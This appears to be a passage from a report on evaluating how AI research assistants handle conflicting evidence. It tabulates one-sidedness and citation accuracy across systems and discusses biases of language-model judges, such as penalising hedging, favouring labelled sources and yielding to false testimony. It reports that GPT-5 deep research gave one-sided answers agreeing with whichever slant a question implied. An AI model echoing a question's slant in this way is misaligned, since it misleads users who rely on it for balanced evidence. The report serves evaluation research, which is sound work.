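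| System | Statements per answer | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 54.7% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 53 | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 35 | 69.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 24 | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 94.8% | 62.1% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.) Every system gave mostly one-sided answers, but the measure of one-sidedness is crude. An answer with 141 statements for one side and one for the other counts as balanced, which favours the longest answers. The measure also penalises an answer for leaving out a view with almost no evidence behind it, so a system could improve its score by adding false balance.

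Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep-research answers had about six citations each, and more than half of them were accurate, yet 97.5% of the relevant statements supposedly had no support in any listed source.

The slanted questions suggest a sixth paired test, which is to ask the same question with the opposite slant. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to both versions, each agreeing with what the question implied.

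### Using a language model as the judge

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement, far too many to pay people for, so they used a language model. On a sample of 100, its judgments correlated at only 0.62 with human ones. Most large tests of conflict handling face the same problem.

People also disagree with one another, so a mismatch between a model judge and a human judge isn't always the model's error. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o and human judges gave the same rating on a three-level scale in 56% of cases. Another human judge who reviewed the disagreements agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human. Model judges can do better on narrow, well-defined questions. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's classifications of citation failures agreed closely with the majority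 of three human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88.

Other biases are more worrying because they affect exactly what a conflict test is meant to measure:

- Hedging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Such a judge would prefer "The bridge opened in 1934" to "The bridge probably opened in 1934", even when the evidence supports only the second.
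- Source labels. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over identical ones from an unknown source, and answers labelled 2025 over ones labelled 1950. A judge could therefore share the bias that a name-swapping test is looking for.
- Popularity. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how often irrelevant cues swayed judges. For cues about what most people prefer, the rate was 8.8% for o4-mini, 19.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.6% for Kimi K2.
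- Memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a supplied reference answer when it contradicted what they remembered. A test that changes a well-known fact may therefore mark the right response as wrong.

A judge that gathers its own evidence can still be misled by false testimony. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that each confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. The one that had also seen a false comment from a supposed expert still marked the work as failed.

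A tester can reduce these biases by asking the judge factual questions instead of asking for an overall grade. "Does the answer mention 1934?" and "Does it attribute 1934 to the record office?" leave less room for a preference about tone than "Is the answer balanced?" Ordinary code can then compare the responses before and after an edit. Invented subjects like Tarnbeck also help, because the judge has no prior knowledge of them.

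People should still check a sample, particularly when faults are rare. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) flagged 21,633 failures in 72,000 automatic test runs, but only 80.6% of its judge's warnings were correct, so roughly 4,200 of the failures may not have been real. The tester can correct a headline rate if the judge's error rates are known. Suppose a judge catches 90% of faults, raises a false alarm on 4% of good answers, and flags 6% of all answers. The true fault rate is then

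$$\frac{0.06-0.04}{0.90-0.04}\approx 0.023$$

At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms, so a person should read them before anyone changes the system.
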